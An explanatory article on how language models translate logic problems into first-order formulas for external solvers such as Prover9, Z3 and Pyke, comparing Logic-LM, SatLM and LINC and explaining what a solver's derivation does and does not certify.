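# Translating problems into first-order logic for external solvers as a checkable form of reasoning

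## What happens when a language model hands a logic problem to a solver?

Solver-aided logical reasoning splits the work of answering a question between two programs. A language model translates the problem from ordinary language into formulas of first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. A second program, the solver, then applies fixed rules to work out what follows from the formulas. A person or another program can inspect the formulas and, with many solvers, a derivation, which is the chain of rule applications that leads from the formulas to the result.

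Logic dominated artificial intelligence until the 1990s. According to *Logic*, a lecture from Stanford's artificial intelligence course CS221, it lost that place because it handled uncertainty badly and because people had to write its rules by hand, which was tedious and did not scale. Language models can now do much of that writing. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) say in *LOGIC-LM* that the main obstacle to using symbolic solvers is translating ordinary language accurately, and that this is exactly the kind of task language models excel at. Their system, Logic-LM, and two others from 2023, SatLM and LINC, set out the method.

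Translating an argument from English into logic can expose a bad inference. The Stanford lecture gives an example. A dime is better than a nickel and a nickel is better than a penny, so a dime is better than a penny. But a penny is also better than nothing, and nothing is better than world peace, so a penny is better than world peace. The two arguments have the same form in English but different forms in logic, because "nothing" does not name an object. "Nothing is better than world peace" becomes "there is no x such that x is better than world peace", and the second conclusion no longer follows.

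### A cockpit in first-order logic

Suppose a problem has three premises: "Only licensed pilots may enter the cockpit", "Ana is a licensed pilot" and "Ben is not".

To write these down, first-order logic needs names for the objects, here ana and ben, and it needs predicates. A predicate stands for a property that an object has or lacks, or for a relation between several objects. Two are enough here: Pilot(x) for "x is a licensed pilot" and MayEnter(x) for "x may enter the cockpit". Connectives build larger formulas out of smaller ones: ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", and → "if … then". Quantifiers make a formula general, with ∀x for "for every x" and ∃x for "there is at least one x". The premises then become:

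- ∀x (MayEnter(x) → Pilot(x))
- Pilot(ana)
- ¬Pilot(ben)

In words, the formula for the cockpit rule is "for every x, if x may enter, then x is a licensed pilot". An if-then formula is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false, so this one is false only if someone without a pilot's licence may enter. The rule still holds if a licensed pilot who is off duty or flying as a passenger has to stay outside. "Every licensed pilot may enter" is a different claim, and its formula would have the arrow the other way round.

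The set of formulas that a model writes for a problem is called a translation, or formalization. A translation is faithful when its formulas mean the same thing as the original sentences. The model also writes a formula for the question, called the query, and the solver has to decide from the premises whether it is true. For example, "Ben may enter" becomes the query MayEnter(ben), and "Ana may enter" becomes MayEnter(ana).

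### Two checks and three answers

If Ana and Ben are the only people, four facts matter: whether each has a licence, and whether each may enter. Each can be yes or no, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible situations. (Logicians call such a situation a "model", which is unrelated to language models.) The premises about the two licences rule out all but four. The cockpit rule removes the two in which Ben may enter without a licence, which leaves two.

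Premises entail a query when every situation that makes the premises true also makes the query true. In an example from Harvard's CS50 course, "It is a Tuesday in January" entails "It is January". Solvers also rely on satisfiability. A set of formulas is satisfiable if at least one situation makes all of them true, and unsatisfiable if none does.

Listing every situation soon becomes hopeless, since each further fact doubles the count. But two questions about satisfiability are enough to sort any query, as Stanford CS221 lays out:

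1. Add the negated query to the premises. If the resulting set is unsatisfiable, the premises cannot be true while the query is false, so they entail it. The answer is True.
2. Otherwise, add the query itself to the premises. If that set is unsatisfiable, the premises rule the query out. The answer is False.
3. If both sets are satisfiable, the premises leave the matter open. The answer is Uncertain.

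(The scheme presupposes that the premises do not already contradict one another.)

Take "Ben may enter". The solver begins with the negated query, ¬MayEnter(ben), and this fits the premises without trouble: Ben has no licence and stays out. So the premises do not entail the query. Next the solver puts in the query itself, and now a contradiction follows in a few steps:

1. MayEnter(ben), the query, taken as true for the test.
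2. MayEnter(ben) → Pilot(ben), the cockpit rule with Ben in place of x.
3. Pilot(ben), from the two lines above.
4. ¬Pilot(ben), a premise, which contradicts line 3.

The premises and the query cannot all be true together, so the answer is False. If the query had been "Ben may not enter", the same four lines would have shown it to be True at the first check, because its negation is "Ben may enter".

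With "Ana may enter" neither check ends in a contradiction. The two situations that fit the premises disagree about her:

| | Ana has a licence | Ana may enter | Ben has a licence | Ben may enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is on duty | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ana is off duty | yes | no | no | no |

Both rows satisfy the rule because no one without a licence gets to enter in either. The formulas don't mention being on or off duty; those labels only make the rows easier to picture. In the off-duty row, the premises are true and the query is false. Such a situation is called a countermodel, and one is enough to show that the premises do not entail the query. In the on-duty row, the premises and the query are both true, so the premises do not entail the query's negation either. The answer is therefore Uncertain, and a reader can confirm this by checking the two rows by hand.

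That third answer depends on a convention called the open-world assumption, under which a statement that the premises neither prove nor refute stays open. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the premises do not prove counts as false. People read a departure board this way, concluding that there is no flight to Oslo if the board doesn't list one. "Ana may enter" would therefore be False under the closed-world assumption, because the premises do not prove it. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, made versions of their test problems under both conventions. Only the open-world version has a third label, Unknown, and only that version contains explicit negative facts. A closed-world problem does not need "Ben is not a licensed pilot", since leaving Ben off the list of pilots already has that effect.

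### What the solvers do

"Solver" covers several kinds of program. They differ in the formulas they accept and in how they search.

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a formula without quantifiers, built from variables that are either true or false, and looks for values that make the formula true. De Moura and Bjørner's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* describes the standard algorithm as a loop in which the solver decides on a value for a variable, propagates whatever that value forces on the others, and backtracks when it reaches a conflict. For the cockpit, a program would first write out the rule once for Ana and once for Ben. With the query MayEnter(ben) added, propagation alone finds the conflict, because Ben has no licence and the rule therefore forces MayEnter(ben) to be false, while the query requires it to be true. The solver has made no decision it could undo, so the set is unsatisfiable.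 In the worst case the search grows exponentially with the number of variables, but modern SAT solvers can check formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") combines a SAT solver with procedures for particular domains, above all arithmetic. If the airline also demanded 500 flight hours, the rule would contain a condition such as hours(x) ≥ 500, and a plain SAT solver cannot interpret "≥". De Moura and Bjørner give a small example in which the formula requires that a is not at least 3, and that a is at least 3 or at least 5. The SMT solver replaces "a ≥ 3" and "a ≥ 5" with two plain variables and passes the result to a SAT solver, which proposes making "a ≥ 3" false and "a ≥ 5" true. An arithmetic component rejects the proposal, because no number is at least 5 and below 3. It adds a formula ruling out that combination, and the SAT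 solver runs again and finds that the formulas cannot all be satisfied. Work with language models usually uses Z3, a solver from Microsoft.

Resolution theorem provers handle quantifiers directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) explains how they work. The prover negates the query, adds it to the premises, and rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". It then repeatedly applies one rule, which infers "p or r" from "p or q" and "not q or r". If this produces the empty clause, which no situation can make true, the prover has found a contradiction and the premises entail the query. To refute "Ben may enter", the prover adds the query itself instead of its negation. The cockpit rule becomes the clause ¬MayEnter(x) ∨ Pilot(x). Matching x with Ben and resolving against ¬Pilot(ben) gives ¬MayEnter(ben), and resolving that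 against the query MayEnter(ben) gives the empty clause.

Two steps are enough there, but a prover has to search for the right clauses to combine, and the length of the search depends a good deal on its strategy. For one textbook example with four starting clauses, the encyclopedia's brute-force derivation takes 21 lines to reach the empty clause, while always working from the most recent result takes 8. Resolution is complete, meaning it can derive the empty clause from any unsatisfiable set. A satisfiable set contains no contradiction, so the search may continue until time runs out. Logic-LM and LINC both use Prover9, which is a resolution prover.

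### Reading and deducing

The usual alternative to a solver is chain-of-thought (CoT), in which the model writes step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language before it answers. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) gives the example question "6/3 − 1?", where the chain is "6/3 is 2. 2 − 1 is 1." and the answer is 1. For Ben, a correct chain might be "Only licensed pilots may enter. Ben is not a licensed pilot. So Ben may not enter."

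A fluent chain of reasoning can be invalid: only licensed pilots may enter, Ana is a licensed pilot, so Ana may enter. This is the fallacy of the converse, which concludes A from "if A then B" and B. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu et al., 2023) reports the same error in GPT-4. Under one rule, people with a certain student visa had to apply for work authorization, and the model inferred that a man held the visa because he needed to apply. A resolution prover cannot make this inference, because its single inference rule does not permit it.

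Deduction can also fail when every step is valid. Saparov and He parsed the chains of reasoning that GPT-3 and InstructGPT wrote and checked each step. Most steps were valid, but when several valid steps were available, the models sometimes followed the wrong branch and never returned to the question. For instance, if a cat is a carnivore, and a carnivore is both a mammal and not herbivorous, there are two valid next steps, and only one may lead to the answer. These models are old, so the finding is weak evidence about current ones, but solvers entirely take over the part of the work where these models failed, which is searching systematically through the options.

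In chain-of-thought, one model both interprets the sentences and draws the conclusions. With a solver, as Pan and colleagues describe the change, the model only has to write the problem down in symbols and no longer has to work out the answer. The model still does the interpreting, so the solver's conclusions are only as good as the formulas it receives. A reader of a chain-of-thought has to judge both what each sentence claims and whether it follows. With a derivation, a program can check that each step follows, and the reader can concentrate on comparing a few formulas with the sentences they translate.

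### The test problems

Pan and colleagues tested Logic-LM on all five collections of problems that recur in the experiments. The collections differ mainly in how closely their English resembles logical formulas.

- PrOntoQA, by Saparov and He, consists of true-or-false questions that a program generated from small, often made-up hierarchies of categories ("Each cat is a carnivore"), and every question yields to repeated use of a single rule: all F are G, this is an F, so it is a G.
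- ProofWriter, by Tafjord and colleagues, contains facts and rules in templated English, such as "If someone is blue then they are kind", with questions that take up to five steps of reasoning.
- FOLIO, by Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022), has 1,430 conclusions over 487 sets of premises, which people with training in logic wrote in natural English and paired with first-order formulas; an inference engine then checked the labels True, False and Unknown.
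- LogicalDeduction, part of the large BIG-bench collection of tests for language models, asks for the order of a few objects, such as books on a shelf, from a minimal set of clues.
- AR-LSAT, by Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2021), gathers 2,046 five-option questions from the American Law School Admission Test of 1991 to 2016, in which the candidate has to order people, divide them into groups or assign them to days or tasks under a list of constraints.

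FOLIO and AR-LSAT are the hard datasets to translate. One FOLIO story lists six types of wild turkey and rules out five for a turkey named Tom, so "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown because no premise mentions Joey. A typical AR-LSAT problem places seven directors on two committees under rules such as "If A serves on X, then B serves on Y", and asks which of five options could be true. This is a question about satisfiability, because an option could be true if at least one arrangement satisfies it along with the rules and the facts in the question.

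## How do Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC work?

All three systems use an existing language model without further training. The prompt contains a few worked examples in which a person has already translated a problem into formulas, and the model then does the same for a new problem. The examples usually put each formula next to the English sentence it translates, and the model's output follows the same format. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *SATLM* that including the English made the translations more faithful. Including it also lets a person check a translation line by line.

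Here is how the cockpit rule, "Only licensed pilots may enter", would look in each system:

- Logic-LM (when the solver is Prover9): `∀x (MayEnter(x) → Pilot(x))`
- SatLM: `ForAll(x: People, Implies(may_enter(x), pilot(x)))`
- LINC: `all x. (MayEnter(x) -> Pilot(x))`

The three formulas mean the same thing. The systems differ mainly in how many translations they generate and how they handle translations a solver can't use.

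### Logic-LM

Logic-LM takes a problem, a question and a list of answer options, and handles them in up to five steps:

1. The problem formulator, which is the language model with a suitable prompt, translates the problem and the question into a formal language.
2. A solver for that language runs the translation.
3. If the solver reports an error, the model receives the error message and revises the translation, and the solver tries again.
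4. If the solver produces a result, a result interpreter matches it to one of the answer options.
5. If no version of the translation runs, the model answers the question by chain-of-thought instead.

Logic-LM uses four formal languages, each with its own solver. Pan and colleagues assigned a language to each dataset beforehand, so the model doesn't have to identify the type of problem.

For PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, the model writes in the style of Prolog, a logic programming language. A translation consists of facts, if-then rules and a query. Each predicate has an extra slot for True or False, so "Ben is not a licensed pilot" becomes Pilot(Ben, False). The solver, Pyke, works by chaining, either starting from the facts and applying every rule whose conditions they meet, or starting from the query and looking for rules that would establish it. For example, the query for whether nails conduct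 electricity is ConductElectricity(Nail, x), and Pyke may return x = True. If the question was whether nails do *not* conduct electricity, the interpreter compares Pyke's True with the False in the question and answers False because they differ. If Pyke finds no value for x, the answer is Unknown.

Chaining is weaker than resolution because it uses a rule in only one direction. In the "Ben may enter" example, the cockpit rule leads from "x may enter" to "x is a licensed pilot", and Pyke can't use it backwards to get from "Ben is not a licensed pilot" to "Ben may not enter". Pyke would return Unknown, whereas Prover9 reaches False in two resolution steps. Pyke would reach False only if the model had also written the rule as "whoever is not a licensed pilot may not enter".

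FOLIO problems need more than this, so the model translates them into full first-order logic for Prover9. The prompt lists the permitted symbols, including ⊕ for "one or the other but not both", and the model must write the predicates, premises and conclusion in that order. In one of the prompt's examples, "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine" becomes ∀x (Drinks(x) → Dependent(x)). The interpreter converts Prover9's three possible results to True, False and Unknown.

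LogicalDeduction problems go to python-constraint, a small software package that searches for values meeting a set of conditions. In one example from the prompt, three vehicles stand in order of age. The model declares a variable for each vehicle, with the possible values 1 (oldest), 2 and 3 (newest), and then writes the constraints:

- `station_wagon == 1`, because the station wagon is the oldest.
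- `minivan > convertible`, because the minivan is newer than the convertible.
- All three values differ.

Three variables with three values each allow 27 assignments. Of these, 6 give every vehicle a different place, 2 of those put the station wagon first, and 1 of those also makes the minivan newer than the convertible. So the convertible is second. The question is which vehicle is the second-newest, and the model translated the options as `station_wagon == 2`, `convertible == 2` and `minivan == 2`. A fixed rule checks each option against the solver's list of solutions and picks the one that matches.

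The last language is used for AR-LSAT, and Pan and colleagues took its grammar from SatLM. The solver is Z3. Here the model has to translate the wording of the question as well as the premises. One example in the prompt assigns six interns at a travel magazine to stories on Romania, Spain and Tuscany, and asks which intern *cannot* work on Tuscany. The option "Farber" becomes `is_unsat(assigned(Farber) == Tuscany)`, which is true if putting Farber on the Tuscany story contradicts the constraints. If the question asked who *could* work on Tuscany, the constraints would stay the same, but the model would have to write the opposite check. The interpreter checks each option separately to find the one that holds.

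Turning the solver's result into an answer is mostly routine, and fixed rules can do it for these five datasets. Pan and colleagues also built an interpreter that uses a language model for results that are hard to put into words by rule, such as a list of vehicles with numbers that has to become "the convertible is the oldest". This adds a second translation, from symbols back to English, and the solver doesn't check either translation.

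### Repair and fallback

The repair loop handles translations that the solver rejects. One FOLIO problem contains the premise that the restaurant Subway has a rating above 9 or is popular with local residents. GPT-4 translated the first half as Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9. This is not a valid formula in the prompt's logical language, which has no ">" sign, and no quantifier binds y. Pan and colleagues' own correction is a single predicate, GreaterThanNine(subway).

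When such an error occurs, Logic-LM sends the model a new prompt with the faulty translation, the solver's error message and examples of common mistakes with their remedies, such as a variable that lacks a quantifier. This loop repeats until the solver accepts the formulas or the number of revisions reaches a limit. On FOLIO, Pan and colleagues tried up to three rounds. The solver returns errors only for formulas it can't process, so the loop doesn't detect a well-formed formula that has the wrong meaning. A successor, *LOGIC-LM++* (Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna, 2024), therefore has the model compare revisions in pairs and judge which is better.

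If the solver cannot run any translation of the problem, Logic-LM falls back on chain-of-thought. Pan and colleagues did not use the repair loop in the main experiments, so Logic-LM fell back as soon as the first translation failed.

Falling back on chain-of-thought makes sense for answering as many questions correctly as possible, since a guess is better than no answer, but it makes Logic-LM's reasoning harder to check. Some answers come from the solver and others from the model's own prose, and an answer such as "B" looks the same in both cases. Anyone who uses the system for its checkable derivations has to record which method produced each answer.

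### SatLM: constraints instead of a program

SatLM uses one formal language and one solver, Z3. Ye and colleagues use "SAT solver" loosely, for any tool that checks whether formulas are satisfiable. The language model writes formulas in a simplified Python syntax, with meaningful variable names and comments in English. Ye and colleagues chose Python because language models' training data contains a lot of it. A short program then converts the text into code that Z3 accepts.

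SatLM calls its method declarative prompting because the model states the problem without saying how to solve it. The paper divides solving a problem into three parts: parsing the text into a formal description, planning the steps that lead to an answer, and executing those steps. With chain-of-thought, the model does all three. In another popular approach, the model writes a Python program and the computer runs it, so the model still has to do the planning. In SatLM, the model does only the parsing, and the solver does the planning and execution.

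A shopping problem from the prompts shows the difference. Jeff pays $560 for 6 pairs of shoes and 4 jerseys, and a jersey costs a quarter as much as a pair of shoes. How much did he spend on shoes? The program computes the price of one pair like this:

`shoes = 560 / (6 + 4 * 1/4)`

To write that line, the model must already have worked out that four jerseys cost as much as one pair of shoes, so that $560 would buy seven pairs. The SatLM version has two constraints:

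- `6 * shoes + 4 * jersey = 560`
- `jersey = shoes * 1/4`

Both follow the wording of the problem, and Z3 does the algebra. A pair costs $80, and Jeff spent $480 on shoes.

The gap is wider with logic problems. One ProofWriter example asks whether the bald eagle visits the dog. The program for it has six steps: the eagle is red, so it visits the squirrel, so the squirrel visits the rabbit, so the eagle is round, so it chases the rabbit, so it visits the dog. A model that can write these steps in order and leave out irrelevant facts has solved the problem before the program runs. The SatLM version states the rules and facts in the order of the text, whether or not they are relevant.

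Ye and colleagues saw no way to write such programs for law school questions, because these questions call for strategies like proof by contradiction, which Python has no built-in support for. In one of their examples, a doctor prescribes exactly five of nine treatments: the antibiotics F, G and H, the diets M, N and O, and the physical therapies U, V and W. At most two can be antibiotics, exactly one must be a diet, and V requires both H and M. There are more rules, but these are enough to answer the question of which two other treatments must be on the list if the doctor prescribes O.

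The answer is U and W. O is the only diet, which excludes M and therefore V. The other four treatments must come from F, G, H, U and W, and at most two can be antibiotics, so both U and W are needed. The SatLM translation contains none of this reasoning. It expresses the diet rule as a line that counts the prescribed diets and sets the total equal to 1. The correct option is `Implies(prescribed(O), And(prescribed(U), prescribed(W)))`, or "if O, then U and W", and Z3 must determine whether the rules entail it.

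Declaring constraints helps less when the text already lays out the calculation in order, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The solver also limits the method, because Z3 can become slow on formulas with quantifiers or products of unknowns. Some problems are also hard to express in first-order logic.

### When is an answer correct?

Ye and colleagues write a problem as a triple (Φ, T, Q). Φ is the set of formulas that describe the problem. T is the theory, which fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and <. Q is the query, the quantity or statement to evaluate. The model supplies Φ and Q, and SatLM identifies T from the symbols in the formulas.

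SatLM gives the example Φ = {x + y = 3, x − y = 1}, with integer arithmetic as the theory and x − 2 as the query. Z3 finds the solution x = 2, y = 1. SatLM then substitutes 2 for x in the query and gets 0.

An answer a is correct, relative to the formulas, if it meets this condition:

∀V. (Φ ⇒ Q = a)

V stands for all the variables in Φ, and ⇒ means "if … then". The condition is that the query has the value a whenever the variables' values satisfy every formula in Φ. In the example, only x = 2 and y = 1 satisfy both equations, and they give x − 2 = 0, so a = 0 meets the condition and a = 1 fails.

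This is entailment again, with a blank to fill in. For a logical question, the blank can be True or False. For "Ben may enter" the value is False, and for "Ana may enter" neither value meets the condition.

The condition does not always single out one answer. If the formulas in Φ contradict one another, no values satisfy them all, so the "if" part is never true and every a meets the condition, 0 and 17 alike. If Φ has several solutions that give the query different values, no a meets it. SatLM has a signal for contradictory formulas and another for several solutions, along with a third for translations that don't run properly:

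- ERROR: the formulas are invalid, for example because of a syntax error, or the solver runs out of time.
- UNSAT: the formulas contradict one another, as in {x = y + 1, y = x + 1}.
- AMBIG: the formulas have more than one solution, as in {x = y + 1, x > 0}, which allows x = 1, y = 0 and also x = 2, y = 1.

The definition of AMBIG is slightly stricter than the condition requires. The formulas in the last example have many solutions, but x − y is 1 in all of them, so if the query were x − y, a = 1 would meet the condition.

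A typical cause of AMBIG is a missing constraint. In one school problem, three numbers add up to 500, the first is 200 and the second is twice the third. The model defined a total as the sum of the three numbers but never wrote that the total is 500, so the third number could be anything. (It should be 100.)

UNSAT often results from the model misreading the problem. Another problem describes rectangles 42 inches wide with an area of 1,638 square inches, and asks how many would reach a total length of 390 inches. The model set the length of a single rectangle to 390 and also to the area divided by the width, which is 39. Z3 cannot satisfy both constraints, so SatLM reports UNSAT.

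The same two lines would run without an error in an ordinary Python program. In Python, "=" stores a value, so the second line would replace 390 with 39 and the program would carry on to a wrong answer. In SatLM, "=" states that two things are equal, and both statements have to hold at once. The Python interpreter can report only the equivalent of ERROR.

SatLM can decline to answer after any of the three signals. It has no repair loop, though Ye and colleagues suggest that a later system could return the signals to the model and ask for a better translation. It also doesn't fall back on chain-of-thought, so its answers always come from Z3. But a wrong translation can still have exactly one solution, and then no signal appears.

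### LINC

LINC, by Olausson and colleagues, uses only first-order logic and only Prover9. What it adds is repetition:

1. The language model translates the premises and the conclusion ten times, independently.
2. Prover9 runs each translation and returns True, False or Uncertain, or reports a syntax error.
3. LINC discards the translations with syntax errors and takes the most common result among the rest. In a tie between two results, the one that appeared first wins.

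The ten translations differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Olausson and colleagues set it to 0.8 for LINC, while Pan and colleagues set it to 0 for Logic-LM so that the model always picks the most probable next word.

The prompt contains up to eight examples from the training part of FOLIO. Olausson and colleagues wrote the formulas for the conclusions themselves, because the training part had formulas only for the premises. They used the same examples for ProofWriter, which has no first-order formulas. ProofWriter therefore tests whether the model can translate longer problems than those in the prompt, because its problems have 18.8 premises on average in their sample, compared with 5.3 in FOLIO.

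One of the examples has these premises:

- All dispensable things are environment-friendly.
- All woodware is dispensable.
- All paper is woodware.
- A worksheet is either paper or environment-friendly.

Two more premises, about good and bad things, don't affect the answer. The conclusion to test is "A worksheet is not dispensable". In the prompt, "either … or" means "one but not both", and is written out as "paper and not environment-friendly, or environment-friendly and not paper". On this reading the worksheet cannot be paper, because paper is woodware, woodware is dispensable, and dispensable things are environment-friendly, so it would be both. It must therefore be environment-friendly. But there is no premise that everything environment-friendly is dispensable, or that nothing environment-friendly is, so the answer is Uncertain.

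LINC counts Uncertain in its vote like any other answer. SatLM would treat the same open question as a failed translation and report AMBIG. LINC's choice suits FOLIO, where the premises leave many questions open. SatLM's suits school problems, such as finding the price of shoes, because these should have one answer and a translation that allows several has probably left out some information.

Suppose that two of the ten translations contain syntax errors, five lead to Uncertain and three to True. LINC drops the two with errors and answers Uncertain, the majority result among the rest. A common error is to use one symbol in two ways. In a problem about the seasons, the model wrote Summer(x) for a property in one formula and used Summer as the name of an object in another, so Prover9 rejected the whole translation. LINC can do without a repair loop because the other translations may avoid the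 mistake. However, for two FOLIO conclusions, none of GPT-4's ten translations was valid, so LINC had no answer.

Voting works well against errors that occur in a minority of translations, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time, because that mistake wins the vote. It also requires ten translations per question, whereas Logic-LM without repairs needs one.

Voting also makes LINC's results harder to check, because it compares the answers but not the formulas behind them. Five translations may lead to Uncertain for five different reasons, and some may be unfaithful. A reader has to choose which of the translations behind the winning answer to inspect. Ye and colleagues also used voting with SatLM, taking the most common answer from 5 or 40 samples per question, depending on the dataset.

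| | Logic-LM | SatLM | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Translates the problem once, into the language assigned to the dataset; revises the translation after an error | Translates the problem into constraints in Python syntax, once or, in the voting version, several times | Translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic ten times |
| What the solver does | Pyke chains rules, Prover9 searches for a contradiction, python-constraint lists solutions, Z3 checks each answer option | Z3 finds values that satisfy the constraints, which give the value of the query | Prover9 returns True, False or Uncertain for each valid translation |
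| What happens on failure | The model gets the error message and tries again, up to a limit; after that it answers by chain-of-thought | The system reports ERROR, UNSAT or AMBIG and can decline to answer | The system drops translations with syntax errors and votes on the rest; if none is left, there is no answer |

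## What does the solver's derivation certify?

A solver's derivation certifies that the query follows from the formulas the language model wrote. The solver never receives the English text, so the derivation can't show that the formulas match it.

### The guarantee and its condition

A solver is sound if it reports an entailment only when the premises entail the query. If a sound solver derives the formal query Q from the formal premises P, then Q is true in every situation that makes all the formulas in P true.

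This is a statement about formulas. To turn it into a statement about the original problem, two further conditions have to hold:

- Whenever the English premises are true, the formulas in P are true.
- Whenever Q is true, the English conclusion is true.

When a sound solver derives Q from P, the formal premises P guarantee the formal conclusion Q. The translation must ensure that the English premises guarantee P and that Q guarantees the English conclusion. If either condition fails, even a flawless derivation doesn't show that the English conclusion follows from the English premises.

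The papers from 2023 attach this condition to their own claims. Pan and colleagues claim that Logic-LM reasons faithfully "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Ye and colleagues claim that SatLM's solution is provably right, "assuming that the parsing is correct", meaning that the model's formulas and query match those of the actual problem. Olausson and colleagues limit LINC's guarantee to the meaning of the formulas, and warn that any information lost in translation may lead the prover to a wrong conclusion.

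Pan and colleagues call reasoning unfaithful when its conclusion does not follow from the steps before it. A sound solver rules this out, but reasoning that is faithful in this sense can still start from a mistranslation of the problem.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, distinguish the validity of a proof from the faithfulness of a formalization. In their experiments, language models write both the formulas and the proof in Lean 4, a proof assistant whose core program, the kernel, checks each proof. A proof is valid if the kernel accepts it, and a formalization is faithful if its formal premises preserve the meaning of the English ones. Kim and colleagues point out that these properties are independent, so a valid proof may rest on an unfaithful formalization.

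### The cockpit rule reversed

Suppose the model misreads "Only licensed pilots may enter the cockpit" and writes the arrow the wrong way round:

∀x (Pilot(x) → MayEnter(x))

This formula means "every licensed pilot may enter". The model translates the other two premises correctly, and the query is "Ana may enter". The solver adds the negated query and finds a contradiction:

1. Pilot(ana) → MayEnter(ana), the reversed rule with Ana in place of x.
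2. Pilot(ana), a premise.
3. MayEnter(ana), from the two lines above.
4. ¬MayEnter(ana), the negated query, which contradicts line 3.

The solver returns True, although the English premises leave the question open. Every step of the derivation is valid, but the mistranslation violates the condition that the formulas in P are true whenever the English premises are. If Ana is off duty and has to stay outside, all three English premises are true, since no one without a licence gets in. The reversed formula is false in that situation, because Ana has a licence and may not enter. The mistranslation therefore excludes the countermodel that made the answer Uncertain.

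It also changes the answer about Ben:

| Query | With the faithful rule | With the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ana may enter | Uncertain | True |
| Ben may enter | False | Uncertain |

The reversed rule has no consequences for people without a licence, so the formulas leave open whether Ben is allowed in. A solver could support the answer "Uncertain" with two situations that satisfy the formulas, one where Ben is allowed in and one where he isn't. Countermodels like these depend on the translation just as derivations do.

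A model reasoning in prose can reach the same wrong answer about Ana by reading the rule correctly and then committing the fallacy of the converse. The solver instead makes a valid inference from a wrong premise. This mistake is easier to find because it is confined to one formula, which a reader can compare with one English sentence. But someone has to make that comparison, since a program that only checks the steps will accept the derivation.

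### Proofs, countermodels and timeouts

The answers True and False each rest on a refutation, a derivation that ends in a contradiction. Establishing Uncertain requires two situations that fit the premises, one where the query is true and one where it is false. Prover9 searches only for proofs, while its companion program Mace4 searches for countermodels by trying situations with few objects.

A search can also stop without a proof or a countermodel. Prover9 ends each run with a numerical code that tells the calling program why it stopped, and the *Prover9 Manual Version 2009-11A* (2009) lists these codes. They have very different consequences for the query:

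| Why Prover9 stopped | Exit code | What follows about the query |
|---|---|---|
| It found the requested number of proofs | 0 | The premises entail it |
| It ran out of things to do | 2 | The premises do not entail it, if the search was complete |
| It reached a limit, such as the time or memory limit | 3 to 6 | Nothing |
| It met a fatal error, such as a syntax error, or crashed | 1 or 102 | Nothing |

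The condition on code 2 matters because a prover may throw away long clauses to save memory. It can then run out of inferences to make even though a proof exists.

A timeout certifies nothing, because the prover may have been one second away from a proof or there may be no proof to find. Software that calls a prover does not always distinguish a timeout from a negative result. Garrette and Klein, in *Interface to the Prover9 Theorem Prover*, provide a Python wrapper that gives Prover9 60 seconds by default. It returns True for code 0 and False for code 2, and raises an exception if the prover reaches a limit. (A comment in the same file instead describes a timeout as returning false.) A second wrapper, published as unicode-fol-kit's *Source code for unicode_fol_kit.atp.prover9_entailment*, searches Prover9's output for the words "THEOREM PROVED" and returns False if they are missing. It also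 returns False when time runs out, and would do the same after a syntax error, since the words would not appear.

False here means only that the wrapper found no proof. Suppose a system uses the second wrapper to check both the query and its negation, and the prover times out twice. The system gets False both times and reports Uncertain. It would give the same answer if the premises entailed neither the query nor its negation.

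The same caution applies to a solver with weak rules. When Pyke returns Unknown for "Ben may enter", this shows only that chaining did not find a value, and Pyke gives no countermodel.

### Why a prover may never stop

A solver for first-order logic needs a time limit, however well it is engineered, because first-order logic is semi-decidable. A program can confirm every entailment, but no program can also recognize every non-entailment.

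A program can confirm entailments because a derivation is a finite text. It can generate all possible derivations in order of length and check each one. If the premises entail the query, a derivation exists and the program eventually reaches it. If they don't, the search goes on forever, and the program can never determine whether a derivation is still to come.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can avoid this in all cases. Turing's argument uses the fact that, for any computer program, we can write formulas that describe its operation step by step and entail "this program stops" exactly when the program does stop. A method that decided every question of entailment could therefore decide whether each program ever stops, which Turing had already shown to be impossible.

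Three premises about people's heights are enough to produce an endless search:

- ∀x ∃y Taller(y, x): for every person there is someone taller.
- ∀x ∀y ∀z ((Taller(x, y) ∧ Taller(y, z)) → Taller(x, z)): anyone taller than a second person is also taller than everyone that person is taller than.
- ∀x ¬Taller(x, x): no one is taller than themselves.

These premises are consistent, but they can all be true only if there are infinitely many people. They do not entail the query "Ana is a licensed pilot," which is unrelated to them. A resolution prover that keeps combining them will derive that someone is taller than Ana, that someone is taller than that person, and so on without end. A search for a countermodel with any finite number of people will also fail.

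Many puzzles don't have this problem. The AR-LSAT and LogicalDeduction puzzles concern a fixed list of people, objects or days, so a solver could in principle try every arrangement, and any search stopped by a time limit would eventually have ended. When the premises use full first-order logic, as in FOLIO, the search is not guaranteed to end.

### A possible answer and a necessary one

When a solver finds a satisfying assignment, it has found one situation in which the formulas are true. The query may have a different value in another such situation. If the solver happens to find the situation in which Ana is on duty, this shows that she *could* be allowed into the cockpit, but not that she is.

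SatLM gets its answers from satisfying assignments, which show only that an answer is possible. In the example with x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, Z3's solution gives the query x − 2 the value 0. One can test whether 0 is the only possible answer by adding the formula x − 2 ≠ 0 and running the solver again. The formulas now have no solution, and this refutation shows that x − 2 is 0 in every situation that satisfies the equations, which is the condition Ye and colleagues set for a correct answer.

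SatLM's AMBIG signal closes the gap in a similar way, because formulas with exactly one solution can give the query only one value.

Logic-LM's rule for LogicalDeduction is less strict. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the rule only checks whether an answer option appears in the solver's list of solutions. In the puzzle about the three vehicles, suppose the model omits the constraint that the minivan is newer than the convertible. Two orders remain, one with the convertible second-newest and the other with the minivan second-newest, so both options match a solution. If the rule required an option to hold in every solution, neither would pass, which would reveal the omission.

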